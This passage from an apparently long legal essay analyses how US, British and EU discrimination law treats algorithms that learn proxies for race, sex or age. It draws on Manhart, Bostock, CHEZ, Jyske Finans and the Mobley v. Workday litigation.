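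The leading case on accuracy is City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978). Women in the department lived longer than men on average and drew their pensions for longer, so the department made them pay 14.84 per cent more into the pension fund than comparable men. The Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but still found a violation, because Title VII protects individuals and many of these women would not outlive the average man. The department argued that it was distinguishing by longevity, but the Court replied that the department had used only sex to predict longevity.

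Accuracy on held-out data is therefore no excuse once a court decides that an employer has classified people by sex or race. It is less clear whether Manhart applies when a model has reconstructed the trait from other data. Suppose the department had deleted sex from its records, trained a model to guess it from shopping habits, and charged 14.84 per cent more to everyone the model labelled female. The Court would almost certainly have ruled the same way. Now suppose the department had trained a model to predict lifespan directly from the same shopping data. It might have charged nearly the same people more, even though no step in the calculation was labelled as sex.

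An auditor could still look for a hidden step of that kind. The formal test in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* searches a program for an intermediate result that is closely associated with a trait and also influences the output. If the auditor found such a step for sex, the second model would look much more like the first, although nobody would have chosen to put the step there.

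Parts of the Manhart opinion support the opposing view. The Court noted that men lived shorter lives partly because they smoked more, and a fund that charged people based on whether they smoked would not have classified them by sex. The Court also acknowledged that equal contributions would favour women as a group, since they would collect more for the same money, and it observed that even a completely neutral practice will have some disproportionate impact on one group or another.

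### But-for causation after Bostock

The employers in Bostock had dismissed workers for being gay or transgender. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read the words "because of" in Title VII as requiring but-for causation, which is tested by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. If an employer dismisses a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal, even if it is not the only cause or the main one.

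If a rejected applicant's race changes but her address, income and debts do not, the lender's model returns the same score and her disparate treatment claim fails. If she had instead been white from birth, she might have grown up in another district and inherited savings, and her score would probably be higher. But the same reasoning would cover Duke Power's Black workers, who would have been more likely to hold a diploma if they had been born white. This version of the test would turn most disparate impact cases into disparate treatment cases, and it changes much more than one thing at a time.

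A plaintiff could also apply the test to the rule by asking whether the district would have a negative weight if race did not help to predict repayment. For a pure proxy, it would not. This question gets closest to what is troubling about learned proxies, but nothing in Bostock requires a court to ask it. Title VII refers to "such individual's race", while the district's weight comes from the records of past borrowers, and a white applicant from the same district gets the same low score.

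Another passage in Bostock is more useful to plaintiffs. Gorsuch imagined an application form with one box to tick if the applicant is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked it would break the law even if it took care never to learn any particular applicant's race or religion. Not knowing an applicant's race is therefore no defence when the rule itself depends on race. A plaintiff challenging a learned proxy would have difficulty relying on this example, because the employer in it wrote race into the rule on purpose.

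### Is a rebuilt trait a classification?

The argument that a learned proxy can amount to intentional discrimination is that a model using proxies can make nearly the same decisions as one using race. If the lender in the omitted-variable example approves anyone whose predicted repayment rate is at least 80 per cent, a model that used only race would reject all 80 Black borrowers and approve all 120 white borrowers. A model that used only district would reject the 100 people inside the districts, 70 of them Black, and so would agree with the first model about 160 of the 200 borrowers. With more proxies, the match could be nearly perfect. It would be strange for the law to ban the first model but let the lender get almost the same decisions by deleting the race column.

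Some courts already accept a version of this argument. In Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach (2013), a case about group homes for recovering addicts, a federal appeals court wrote that a policy can be discriminatory on its face if its neutral criteria are so closely associated with a group that using them amounts to using the trait. A standard example is using grey hair as a proxy for age. By the same reasoning, a combination of features that identified race at least as reliably ought to qualify. A single district where 30 per cent of the borrowers are white might not qualify, and there is no settled figure for how close the association must be.

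Nachbar notes in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) that some scholars go further and argue that current law prohibits even unintentional bias if it is systematic. The text of Title VII offers them some support, since it separately forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race. But the Supreme Court relied on this provision in Griggs, so a claim under it may simply be a disparate impact claim.

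The argument against finding intent is that nobody chose the classification. The lender's staff did not select race as a criterion or set the weight the model gives to district. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019) describes disparate treatment in credit pricing as direct consideration of a forbidden characteristic, and the model uses only an address. Under *Feeney*, even a very strong correlation is not necessarily a classification. Almost all the veterans in that case were men, but the Court treated the preference for veterans as neutral because it also disadvantaged the many men who had never served.

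Opponents also worry that if correlation with a protected trait were enough, a lender that considered income or debts would be committing disparate treatment. This is a strong objection to a test based on correlation alone. It is a much weaker objection to a test that also depends on why the model uses the feature, because that test would allow a lender to consider heavy debts but not a pure proxy. The lack of a human choice is the more serious problem for plaintiffs, since courts have long treated intent as part of disparate treatment.

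### Barocas and Selbst, and the replies

Barocas and Selbst concluded that the disparate treatment standard does little to regulate discriminatory data mining. They wrote that such discrimination is "almost always an unintentional emergent property" of an algorithm's use. It comes from earlier prejudiced decisions, flawed data, or patterns of inequality that do predict the outcome, so a court will usually find no one with a bad motive. They thought disparate impact was the best hope for those affected, though not a very good one, because a defendant can justify a model by showing that it predicts well.

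Courts have so far given plaintiffs little encouragement to argue that a model's discrimination was intentional. In Mobley v. Workday, a case against a maker of hiring software, a federal judge in 2024 dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims go ahead.

Páez accepts most of Barocas and Selbst's account and proposes a negligence standard. He argues that by 2021 researchers had found bias in so many hiring systems that any employer should have foreseen it. So an applicant would need to show only that the employer took no precautions, and the employer would have to produce evidence of its efforts to avoid bias. The proposal suits learned proxies because it concerns what the employer could have prevented. But Páez bases his claim that most such systems discriminate on a fairly small set of examples, and he acknowledges that his proposal would need new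 legislation.

Another reply is that courts made the intent standard narrower than it had to be. Selmi (2006) argued that disparate impact theory was partly to blame, because lawyers came to think of impact as beginning where intent ends, which left a theory of intent that still depends on animus and motive. Disparate impact claims did not make up for this in court. Páez reports that in Selmi's sample of disparate impact decisions from the 1980s to the early 2000s, plaintiffs won 19.2 per cent of those in the appeals courts and 25.1 per cent of those in the district courts.

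In *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021), Selmi argues that disparate impact is adequate for reviewing algorithms, including models that nobody can interpret. He does not conclude that algorithms need a broader idea of intent. He also argues that critics should compare algorithms with the biased people they replace, and cites a study in which online mortgage lenders discriminated less than traditional ones. This is a fair point about policy, but it does not help a rejected applicant whose only remaining claim requires intent.

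Nachbar looks for intent in the people who deploy the model. He argues that a computer cannot reveal its purpose and that courts cannot sensibly ask whether to believe it. Current language models do give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision. Nachbar would have courts question the employer, as they did when employers relied on written tests and personnel policies. He thinks the law needs only one change, a rule that employers cannot defend themselves by saying that a machine made the decision.

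Nachbar's rule would stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming their software, but it would not supply the missing intent. The lender would say it rejected the applicant because the model predicted default. That would be true, and the lender might know of no other reason, so the applicant would struggle to show that the stated reason was a pretext.

### Pure and mixed proxies

Harned and Wallach describe how many orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s to reduce bias against women. The judges could still hear the applicants' shoes, so the orchestras laid carpet or had applicants take their shoes off. Footsteps were a pure proxy because they indicated sex and had nothing to do with how well anyone played, which made them easy to exclude. Harned and Wallach note that pure proxies are rare. Most proxies are more like a borrower's district that indicates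 a protected trait but also affects repayment, because frequent flooding there makes loans harder to repay.

The lender's two versions of the district feature get the same answers under some tests and different answers under others.

| Test | Pure proxy (weight −0.12) | Mixed proxy (weight −0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone act from a bad motive? | No | No |
| Does the score change if only the applicant's race changes? | No | No |
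| What weight is left if race no longer helps to predict repayment? | 0 | −0.05 |
| Does the lender have a non-racial reason to keep the feature after an audit? | No | Yes, for part of the weight |

With a mixed proxy, the third test gives different results for different applicants. Suppose the cut-off is a predicted repayment rate of 80 per cent, and one applicant's rate is 90 before her district is counted. The district's full weight lowers her rate to 73, so the lender rejects her. The district's own effect would have left it at 85, so the part of the weight that comes from race is a but-for cause of her rejection. A second applicant starts at 84. Her rate is 67 with the full weight and would still be only 79 without the racial part, so race is not a but-for cause of her rejection even on this generous version of the test.

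If an employer had used such a model, the second applicant could rely on Title VII's rule that race need only be a motivating factor, but she would have to explain whose motive it was.

With a pure proxy, everyone who falls below the cut-off because of their district is in the first applicant's position. After an audit, the lender can defend using the feature only on the ground that it carries information about race. With a mixed proxy, the lender can also cite the floods, but they justify a weight of only −0.05. If the lender knows this and keeps the weight at −0.17, it is knowingly relying on race for about 70 per cent of that weight.

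## Direct discrimination without intent in British and European law

If the mortgage lender operated in Britain or the European Union, a rejected applicant would not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Direct discrimination depends on the ground of a decision, whatever the motive, and the lender could hardly ever justify it. In a claim of indirect discrimination, which depends on effects, the lender has a defence if its model is a proportionate way to meet a legitimate aim. The lender would almost always lose this defence if a court accepted that using a learned proxy for race amounts to deciding on the ground of race.

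As Parviainen explains in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (2024), the EU directives define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably on a protected ground than another in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. British law draws much the same distinction.

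Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, notes that direct discrimination has only narrow exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements and some differences of treatment by age. There is no exception for accurate predictions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. The US Supreme Court ruled against Los Angeles in *Manhart* for much the same reason.

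### James v Eastleigh

Eastleigh council, in southern England, let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because the council's subjective reason had nothing to do with his sex.

In 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the ruling made intention, motive and purpose irrelevant, and the test is whether the claimant would have received the same treatment but for his sex. The council's wish to help pensioners therefore did not excuse the difference in treatment. *Result Decides Dscrimination not Motive* reports that the judges treated pension age as an inherently discriminatory criterion, so they did not need to examine why the council had adopted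 it.

This is the same but-for test that the US Supreme Court later used in Bostock, but here it covers pension age, a proxy for sex. Mr James's pension age would change if his sex did, because a statute links the two. A borrower's address, by contrast, would stay the same if her race changed.

British courts have since required an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the trait. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. At Eastleigh, the people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay to swim were all men, though men over 65 swam free. The lender's districts fail this test because 30 of the 100 borrowers who live there are white.

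### CHEZ and the reason for a practice

A case about electricity meters looks more like the lender's. The Bulgarian supplier CHEZ normally mounted its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground, but in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them about six metres up. According to Law and Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015), the company's reason was that people had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained of ethnic discrimination. She could bring the claim whether or not she was Roma.

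The Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. Cox (2015), a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, gives the example of a company that selects districts because of their Roma population.

Even if ethnicity had played no part, the practice was probably unjustified indirect discrimination, because it stigmatised every resident of the district. CHEZ wanted the Court of Justice to compare Gizdova mahala only with districts that had similar levels of tampering. The court instead compared it with the other urban districts the company supplied, as Cox reports. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters before the Bulgarian court gave judgment,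 so that court did not have to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect.

If the lender keeps using district after an audit has shown it to be a pure proxy, a court could find that the lender has "maintained" the practice for reasons relating to race. Feeney's distinction between "because of" and "in spite of" would not protect the lender, since its regret about the effect on Black applicants concerns only its motive. The argument is weaker for the period before the audit, because CHEZ was about a decision that managers made, whereas nobody at the lender had thought about race.

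### Jyske Finans

Two years later the Court of Justice ruled for Jyske Finans, a Danish credit company. The company had asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and its free-trade partners. The Court found no direct discrimination based on ethnic origin. In a passage that *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* quotes, it reasoned that ethnic origin depends on many factors, some objective and some subjective, and that nobody can presume each state has only one ethnic group. It also rejected the claim of indirect discrimination, because the extra check applied to everyone born outside those countries and not to one ethnic group in particular.

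CHEZ and Jyske Finans are compatible because the claimants relied on different arguments. Nikolova could argue that ethnicity explained why the company had chosen her district. Huskic had to argue that country of birth was so closely linked to ethnicity that using one meant using the other. A borrower who challenges the lender's use of district can try either argument, but the second looks difficult after Jyske Finans.

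### The argument that some algorithms discriminate directly

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. They therefore consider it legally mistaken and undesirable to focus on indirect discrimination law, which most European scholars had expected to deal with biased models.

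They identify two ways this can happen. Sometimes the criterion is inherently discriminatory, as pension age was in James. If a hiring model scores candidates from girls' schools lower than those from boys' schools, Kelly-Lyth would treat this as direct sex discrimination even if nobody wrote the rule. In other cases, a protected trait influences the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not, which lawyers call subjective discrimination. The three argue that a model which learns from biased past decisions to prefer one group's characteristics has acquired the equivalent of a recruiter's implicit bias. By this reasoning, the St George's admissions program, which copied its staff's racist and sexist evaluations, would have discriminated directly.

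Kelly-Lyth argues that the EU directives prohibit discrimination in certain decisions without requiring a culpable individual, so an employer could be liable for a model's biased choice even though the model has no mind and no employee made the choice. Similarly, an employer whose paper scoring sheet deducted five points for attending a girls' school would be liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. Australian law, by contrast, requires a "person" to discriminate, so it may not cover decisions that software makes alone.

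The scoring sheet is a good analogy for inherently discriminatory criteria but is less helpful for subjective discrimination, where judges have relied on their intuitions about how people think. Kelly-Lyth also recognises that a model's training data may not reveal whether the model has copied bias or found a useful pattern. Slow speech might predict sales because customers can follow it more easily, or because customers prefer men and men speak more slowly, in which case predicting sales comes close to predicting sex.

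### Testing for capacity and use

The three later worked with the computer scientist Hilde Weerts on *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, which leaves subjective discrimination aside because the case law gives no clear test that could apply to a machine. For inherent discrimination, it proposes a two-step test. The first step, proxy capacity, requires an inextricable link between the trait and a feature or combination of features. The second, proxy use, requires that this proxy significantly influence the claimant's worse outcome, though it need not be the main cause.

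The second step rules out traits that only form part of the background. Suppose a woman who works at a women-only gym steals from a bag in the changing room and loses her job. She could enter the room only because she is a woman, but the gym dismissed her for theft.

The paper illustrates capacity with the Adult dataset, which holds 1994 census records for 48,842 Americans. One measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The best single proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the householder, which scored 0.271. The paper's counts imply that an exact copy of sex would score only about 0.64 in these data, although the paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 1.

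An average score can also hide a nearly perfect proxy. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, 19,715 were male, and of the 2,331 wives, 2,328 were female. The overall score is moderate because categories such as "own child" reveal little about sex. A table of counts shows the link, but it can mislead when the numbers are small. All 23 people born in Laos were in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but 23 people are too few to prove much. Jyske Finans also suggests that a court would not accept country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin.

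Pairwise measures also miss combinations of features that together reveal a person's sex. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year. Neither the school's name nor a graduation date alone identifies a man, but together they do if he graduated before the change. An auditor can look for such combinations by training a second model to predict sex from the same features, ideally a model of the same type as the one being audited, so that it can find the same patterns. A successful prediction still shows only an association. Searching many combinations and subgroups produces false alarms. If 1,000 unrelated combinations each had a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, about 50 would do so by luck.

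Proxy use is easier to measure when the proxy is a single feature. The auditor changes that feature, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If the lender's model predicts repayment from district alone, moving an applicant out of the districts raises her predicted repayment rate from 76 to 88 per cent, which turns a rejection into an approval when the cut-off is 80 per cent.

The method has trouble with features that affect one another. A hiring model might give little weight to a candidate's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Changing only the subject would then barely move the score, even though a different degree might have led the candidate to gain more experience. Images are harder still. A saliency map highlights the pixels a prediction is most sensitive to, but it does not show whether they matter because of skin colour. Text can also be difficult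 to alter. An auditor can easily delete the word "women's" from a résumé, but a writing style typical of women has no obvious neutral version.

The lender's model satisfies the use step, so an applicant's claim would depend on capacity. The paper presents its test as a way to find warning signs, so a model that passes could still discriminate directly in some other way.

### How close a proxy must be

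The Court of Justice has accepted proxies that the British test of exact correspondence would exclude, but Parviainen finds its decisions somewhat inconsistent.

| Case | Criterion | Protected trait | Close enough for direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekker (1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| Hay (2013) | Marriage, when same-sex couples could not marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Jyske Finans (2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |
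| Bedi (2018) | Entitlement to an early pension | Disability | No |
| WABE (2021) | Wearing any visible sign of belief | Religion or belief | No |
| Müller (2021) | Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of belief | Religion or belief | Potentially |

In Hay, a French collective agreement gave extra leave and a bonus only to employees who married. Opposite-sex couples in civil partnerships were also denied these benefits, but they could have married, unlike same-sex couples. In Müller, a ban on large signs would also apply to someone who wore a large political badge.

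Parviainen suggests that courts could look at two proportions: the share of people disadvantaged by the proxy who have the trait, and the share of people with the trait who are disadvantaged by the proxy. The closer either comes to 100 per cent, the stronger the case for direct discrimination. For the lender's districts, the first is 70 per cent and the second is 87.5 per cent (70 of the 80 Black borrowers live there). Neither figure settles whether the discrimination is direct, and no court has decided whether an overlap of 80 or 90 per cent is enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European law deliberately has no fixed statistical thresholds, because how serious a disparity is depends partly on the type of harm and the history of the group.

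The second proportion is too generous a test on its own. Parviainen applies it to a real screening tool that favoured applicants named Jared. This preference excluded almost all women, so she considers the name inextricably linked to sex, although nearly half of the people excluded were men. But a preference for any very rare qualification would exclude almost all women and almost all men. The name Jared is suspicious because practically everyone who benefits from the preference is a man.

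*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* suggests that claimants have succeeded because the criterion would not have applied to them but for the protected trait, not because the two were closely correlated. Pregnancy is the standard example of an inextricable link with sex, yet it correlates only weakly with sex because most women are not pregnant at any given time. On this reading, a combination of addresses and shopping habits that identified race in 99 cases out of 100 might not be inextricably linked to race, because nothing about being Black makes a person live or shop in a particular way. The paper acknowledges that no court has stated this rule. The rule would explain much of the case law, but under it claimants could challenge the most accurate learned proxies only as indirect discrimination, unless they could rely on CHEZ.

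### The case for treating most learned bias as indirect

Indirect discrimination law helps claimants because they can start from the model's effects without having to find the proxy. Parviainen reports that most scholars consider indirect discrimination easier to prove and better suited to catching proxy discrimination. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* reaches a similar view about medical algorithms, but warns that patients may still find indirect discrimination hard to detect.

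There is also an objection of principle to calling unintended discrimination direct. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, would call discrimination direct when the decision-maker regards the trait as a factor in favour of the adverse treatment. A lender that does not know what its model is doing does not regard race this way. If courts still called its conduct direct discrimination, the lender could not defend itself by arguing that its model was fairer than the loan officers it replaced.

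In Kelly-Lyth's employment example, a company replaces its managers' assessments with a tool that scores women lower on average but shows less bias than the managers did. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker would accept the tool as proportionate if it significantly reduced bias and was the least biased algorithm available. This proportionality argument is irrelevant if the tool discriminates directly.

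This is a good reason to be cautious about calling a model directly discriminatory just because it learned from biased data. It doesn't justify returning decisions to the managers, because their implicit bias may be direct discrimination too. It is also a poor defence of a pure proxy, which helps the lender only as a stand-in for race. Features such as heavy debts belong under indirect discrimination, where the lender can explain why they matter.

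### How European authorities have classified real systems

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on how Facebook delivered job advertisements. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, had brought the complaint with the campaign organisation Global Witness. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Facebook's algorithm mainly showed "typically female professions" to women. The institute found that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this.

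MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the institute classified the practice as indirect discrimination, so Meta could try to justify its system, but it failed to do so. The institute's opinions are not binding, but this one shows that a claimant can win under the indirect standard without proving that the algorithm used sex or an exact proxy for it. France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements treated men and women differently, and RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm* lists the case as indirect discrimination.

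An Italian court also found indirect discrimination in a 2020 case about Deliveroo's algorithm, which lowered riders' rankings when they missed shifts, even if they were on strike. *Counterfactual fairness* describes how the system made allowances for accidents at work and platform failures but ignored some other reasons for absence. The court found that the company had deliberately designed it that way. Indirect discrimination can therefore include a choice the company made knowingly.

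Facial recognition systems raise a different problem because they make more mistakes with groups that are underrepresented in their training data. In November 2026, Lorch and Streitbörger, in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, described a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its identity check had failed to recognise his face. Kelly-Lyth writes that existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover these errors, though she finds it artificial to deny that the people affected are disadvantaged because of race. Germany is reforming its general equality law, but Lorch and Streitbörger report that the draft does not address algorithmic discrimination.

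## Proving that a model causes a disparity

A rejected applicant who sues under the effects standard first has to name a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The mortgage lender's applicant could name the whole model, its use of district, or the cut-off. If she names the model, she needs only the applications and the decisions. If she names district, she also has to work out how much of the gap comes from that feature, which is difficult when address, income and debts are correlated. In employment cases, Title VII's exception for processes whose elements can't be separated for analysis should let plaintiffs name a complex model as a whole.

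### Wal-Mart and dispersed discretion

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) call the duty to name a practice the doctrine's "most persistent obstacle". Their main example is Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes (2011), in which a group of women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees, alleging sex discrimination in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart left most of these decisions to local managers.

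The Supreme Court refused to let the case go ahead as a class action. It accepted that letting managers use their own judgement can count as an employment practice, but said the women had not shown that thousands of managers used that judgement in a common way. Their sociological expert thought Wal-Mart's culture left it open to sex bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes determined 0.5 per cent or 95 per cent of the decisions.

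The Court decided only whether the claims belonged in one lawsuit, not whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. It also repeated an older statement that if an employer uses a biased test, everyone the test may have harmed can sue together. A model that scores every applicant looks much more like a test than like thousands of managers making their own decisions.

### Robust causality

In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), a Dallas non-profit complained that a state agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory effects, but it wrote that a "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create", so an imbalance alone is not enough.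 The following year the trial judge ruled against the non-profit because it had not tied the pattern to a specific policy.

Selection rates are better evidence of a model's effect than population figures, because they cover only people the model scored. Suppose 30 per cent of a city's residents are Black but only 15 per cent of the lender's borrowers are. This gap is weak evidence about the model, since fewer Black residents may have applied or the lender may have advertised elsewhere.

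The applicant must also rule out chance. In the example from the first section, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants, or 780 of 1,400 overall (55.7 per cent). If race made no difference, the typical size of a chance gap between the two rates would be

√[0.557 × 0.443 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.029.

The observed gap of 0.15 is about five times the size that chance would typically produce, and courts have usually looked for more than two or three times. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the gap would be only 1.6 times its typical chance size, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. A plaintiff who can see only one small employer's records may therefore fail to prove a disparity that would be obvious in a vendor's records from hundreds of employers.

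Duke Power lost in Griggs even though it did not create North Carolina's segregated schools. On that reading, a practice causes a disparity if the selection rates would have been closer without it, so the lender's model could cause the gap even if the lender did not create the differences in savings and debts behind it. The Justice Department read causation more strictly in its 2026 opinion.

### Are models easier to test than people?

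The law professor Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that disparate impact doctrine is "a poor fit" for data-driven employment decisions. As Kim and Eisler summarise her objection, the elements of a claim do not neatly fit these systems. She preferred to rely on Title VII's separate ban on classifying workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities. She also worried about the employer's defence, because a model can find correlations that predict an outcome without anyone knowing why.

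Kim and Eisler think this gets things backwards, at least for disparities that consistently favour one group over another. They argue that three properties make algorithms easier to challenge than people:

- Consistency: a model applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to every applicant. A tired manager may judge two identical résumés differently. Language models add some randomness, but their average behaviour over many applicants is stable enough to measure.
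- Replicability: an expert can run the model again, change one input and measure the difference.
- Flatness: a model has one set of inputs and one set of weights. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria, office culture, mood and unconscious bias, and nobody can separate them reliably.

They also reject the common complaint that models are black boxes, arguing that human minds are harder to inspect and that a plaintiff at this step needs to know only what went into the model and what came out. The résumé experiment by An and colleagues, which they cite, supports the second point, since nobody had to explain how the language models worked.

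If they are right, it is odd that so few people have sued. Kim and Eisler attribute this to applicants' lack of information. Many do not know that an algorithm assessed them, let alone which one in a chain of programs turned them down. Those who do know see only their own result, but they need everyone's results, broken down by race or sex.

Kim and Eisler's argument works well for a single model that an expert can run on a full set of records. But a model produces a disparity only when somebody applies it to particular people with a particular cut-off. The lender's simple model predicts a repayment rate of 76 per cent inside certain districts and 88 per cent outside. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, it approves 90 of the 120 white borrowers and 10 of the 80 Black borrowers, a disparity of 62.5 percentage points. With a cut-off of 75 per cent, it approves everyone, so there is no disparity.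 In a city where Black and white borrowers were equally likely to live in those districts, the disparity would be zero at any cut-off.

If a vendor sold this model to 50 lenders, some would have a large disparity and others none, even though they all had the same weights. The vendor could blame its customers' cut-offs, and a customer could blame the vendor's weights. Replicability also requires the expert to have the version that made the decisions. If the vendor has since retrained the model and kept no copy, nobody can run the old version. Flatness is a property of one model, so it disappears when a recruiter ignores the score for some candidates and rejects others for her own reasons.

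### Mobley v. Workday

A case in California is testing these arguments. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's recruitment software and been rejected for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

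Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. She ruled on the amended complaint in July 2024, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). At that stage she had to accept his factual allegations as true and decide only whether they stated a plausible claim.

Workday argued that discrimination law does not cover a software vendor. Lin disagreed, because the statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to its software the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, since the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin did dismiss the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

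Lin was also concerned about a gap in the law. Suppose a vendor deliberately built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and hid this from its customers. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew about it. It seemed to her that without liability for agents, nobody would be held responsible.

Mobley's disparate impact claims survived. Lin accepted the use of Workday's screening tools as a specific practice. The tools varied with each customer's preferences, but rejections from many employers in different industries made it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory "common component". She inferred causation from the number and timing of the rejections, the allegations of biased training data, and published research on similar systems, including Amazon's abandoned résumé tool.

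Lin compared Mobley's record to that of a hundred qualified applicants with his traits who had all failed at one employer. This was generous, because a hundred applications from one man are not independent. If something on his résumé unrelated to race, age or disability lowered his score on one application, it would have done so on all of them. The comparison was enough for the complaint to proceed, but at trial Mobley would need data about other people.

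Mobley's claims of intentional race and age discrimination failed on the same facts. Lin accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred his race and age from his résumé, which listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college. But he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended the tools to discriminate. He argued that the company knew about their effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, Lin wrote, awareness is not enough to show intent. She left him free to ask to revive these claims if he found evidence of intent.

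### A "unified policy"

The age claims were the first to become a group case. Under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, people join such a case by opting in, and a judge decides early whether potential members are similar enough for the court to notify them. Lin approved a nationwide group in May 2025 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The group covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

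Workday argued that there was no common policy, since customers choose which features to turn on and the effects could differ between employers. Lin called the recommendation system a "unified policy" and reasoned that its overall effect on older applicants was a question common to the whole group. She cited a case in which Costco's expert wanted to examine promotions region by region because some regions showed no discrimination. The judge in that case relied on national figures because the company's promotion practices came from top management.

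Differences in applicants' qualifications did not prevent them from proceeding as a group either. Lin held that applicants who intended to apply again could seek an order to stop the practice if it prevented them from competing on equal terms, even if they would not have got the job. Their qualifications could still affect any claim for damages.

Kim and Eisler write that Workday's algorithm is exactly the kind of practice that was missing in Wal-Mart. The order supports them only in part. Lin noted that a uniform policy can satisfy the stricter test the Supreme Court applied in Wal-Mart. But she was using a standard close to plausibility, and her decision only allowed the court to notify potential members. She expressly left Workday free to show later that its system does not operate in a unified way.

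### Rulings in 2026

In March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, HR Dive reports. Workday wanted to appeal immediately, but she refused permission in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In between, on 22 June, Lin let claims under California law go ahead. Workday had argued that the state's law does not protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin rejected this argument because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

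The same ruling revived one woman's disability discrimination claim, which Lin had earlier dismissed. The woman, who has asthma and has survived cancer, amended her complaint to link her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery (HR Dive). She alleges a learned proxy like the one the lender's model uses, but with employment gaps instead of districts. An employer may have its own reasons to care about such gaps, so they are more likely to be a mixed proxy than a pure one.

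Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools assess only qualifications, do not make hiring decisions, and undergo rigorous testing for harm to protected groups.

### Who holds the data

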